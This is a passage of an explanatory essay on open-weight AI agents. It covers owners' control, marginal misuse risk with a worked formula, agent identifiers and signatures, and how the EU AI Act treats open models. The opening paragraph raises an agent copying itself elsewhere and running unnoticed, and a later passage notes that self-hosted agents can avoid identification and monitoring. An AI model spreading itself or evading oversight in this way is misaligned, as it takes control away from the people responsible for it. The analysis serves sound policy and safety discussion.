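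The owner of an open-weight agent can still unplug the computer. The worry is that the owner may want the harm, not be paying attention, or have lost control because the agent has copied itself elsewhere. To spread, an agent would need suitable hardware, and one of the largest models needs so many processors that their owner might notice it running. A weaker model could run unnoticed on a gaming computer, so hardware becomes less of an obstacle as small models improve.

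Supporters of open weights point out that letting one company control access is also a risk. The company can cut off lawful users by mistake or for commercial reasons, as Google did with its "zero tolerance" suspensions. Axios reported that some OpenClaw users responded to Anthropic's April decision by looking into models they could run themselves. They would still depend on someone to release new models, but no provider could cut off their access to the one they already had.

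Privacy is another reason to run a model at home. The monitoring that may expose a spy also covers other users' emails and calendars. A provider can promise not to keep the text, as Anthropic does for some organizations with a version of Claude Code that has no data retention, but the customer has to trust that promise. Keeping less text also leaves less evidence for investigating misuse.

Open models also help outside researchers. The studies of written reasoning by Anwar and colleagues and by Young both relied on open-weight models. A company could give selected researchers similar access without releasing the model publicly, but it would then choose who can examine its product.

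### What an open model adds

A model that can help criminals isn't necessarily worth withholding, because they may be able to get help elsewhere. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the harm they make possible beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. The assessment also has to account for existing defenses and how easily people could strengthen them. Kapoor and colleagues found that most studies of misuse hadn't assessed marginal risk.

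A simple calculation shows how the answer depends on the provider's controls. Let *h* be the chance that an attack succeeds with the best hosted model if nobody interferes, *s* the share of those attacks that the provider stops, and *o* the chance of success with the open model. If attackers choose whichever works better, the open model raises their chance of success by

max(0, *o* − *h*(1 − *s*))

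Suppose attackers have a 40% chance of success with the hosted model if the provider stops nothing (*h*), and a 30% chance with the open model (*o*). If the provider stops three quarters of the attacks, the chance with the hosted model falls to 10%, and releasing the open model triples it. If the provider stops only a tenth, attackers already have a 36% chance, and releasing the weaker open model doesn't increase it.

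The real values are unknown. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign chose Claude although China had good open-weight models of its own, and criminals go to a lot of trouble to steal access to hosted models. This suggests the stronger models were worth the risk of detection. But Anthropic can see only the attackers who use Claude, and no provider can count those who run an open model on their own machines.

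Critics of the marginal-risk test make the good point that if each new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can pass, even though ten of them together add a great deal of risk. A fairer test would also compare the risk after a release with what it would be if developers had stopped releasing weights some time ago.

If open models arrive four to ten months after closed ones of similar ability, defenders can use the closed models in the meantime to find and fix weaknesses. This helps with software flaws, provided people install the fixes, but it helps less against fraud, which often exploits people's trust.

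### Making agents identifiable

A website that wants to admit some agents and block others has to tell them apart, but software can put any name in a request. For example, according to OpenClaw's documentation, its requests with one type of login carry a Claude Code version number, which Anthropic uses to decide whether to allow newer models.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) considers three measures: identifiers that show an agent is involved, monitoring while it works, and logs of what it did. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier. A shop dealing with an agent could then look up information such as its past incidents, and investigators could trace harm to a particular copy.

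Digital signatures make an identifier hard to forge. The company that runs an agent keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one. For each request, its software uses the secret key to calculate a signature, and the website checks it with the public key. Nobody without the secret key can produce a signature that passes. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests this way, and Visa has introduced a similar system for agents that shop.

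A valid signature shows who sent a request, but not whether the purpose is honest. An agent can also omit the signature and pass as a person's browser. Websites could treat all unsigned visitors with suspicion, but this would burden people who value their anonymity or run their own agents. Chan, Ezell and colleagues recognized that people who host agents themselves could avoid such measures. They suggested that companies renting out computing power or online services might make the measures a condition of access, but warned that this could threaten privacy and concentrate power.

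### How EU law treats open models

The EU's AI Act gives developers of most open models lighter duties. All developers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They must also keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model, but developers of free and open-source models are exempt from these two duties unless the model is among the most powerful.

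To qualify for the exemption, a model must have published weights and a license that lets people use, change and share it. The European Commission's guidelines exclude licenses that restrict commercial use. Kimi K3's license restricts it, so the model probably doesn't qualify.

The exemption also disappears if a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Training takes roughly 6*ND* calculations, where *N* is the number of parameters active for each token and *D* is the number of training tokens. A model with 104 billion active parameters, like Kimi K3.1 Pro, would pass the threshold at

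*D* = 10²⁵ / (6 × 104 × 10⁹) ≈ 16 trillion tokens

while one with 27 billion would need about 62 trillion. Developers of models above the line have to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. Someone who downloads a model and retrains it slightly doesn't usually take on these duties. Under the guidelines, that generally happens only when the retraining uses more than a third of the original computing power.

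Free and open-source scaffolds are mostly outside the Act as well, unless they fall under its rules on banned practices, high-risk uses or transparency. The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. For an open-weight model, such an order could remove the official download and discourage European companies from hosting it, but it would not affect a copy on someone's own computer.
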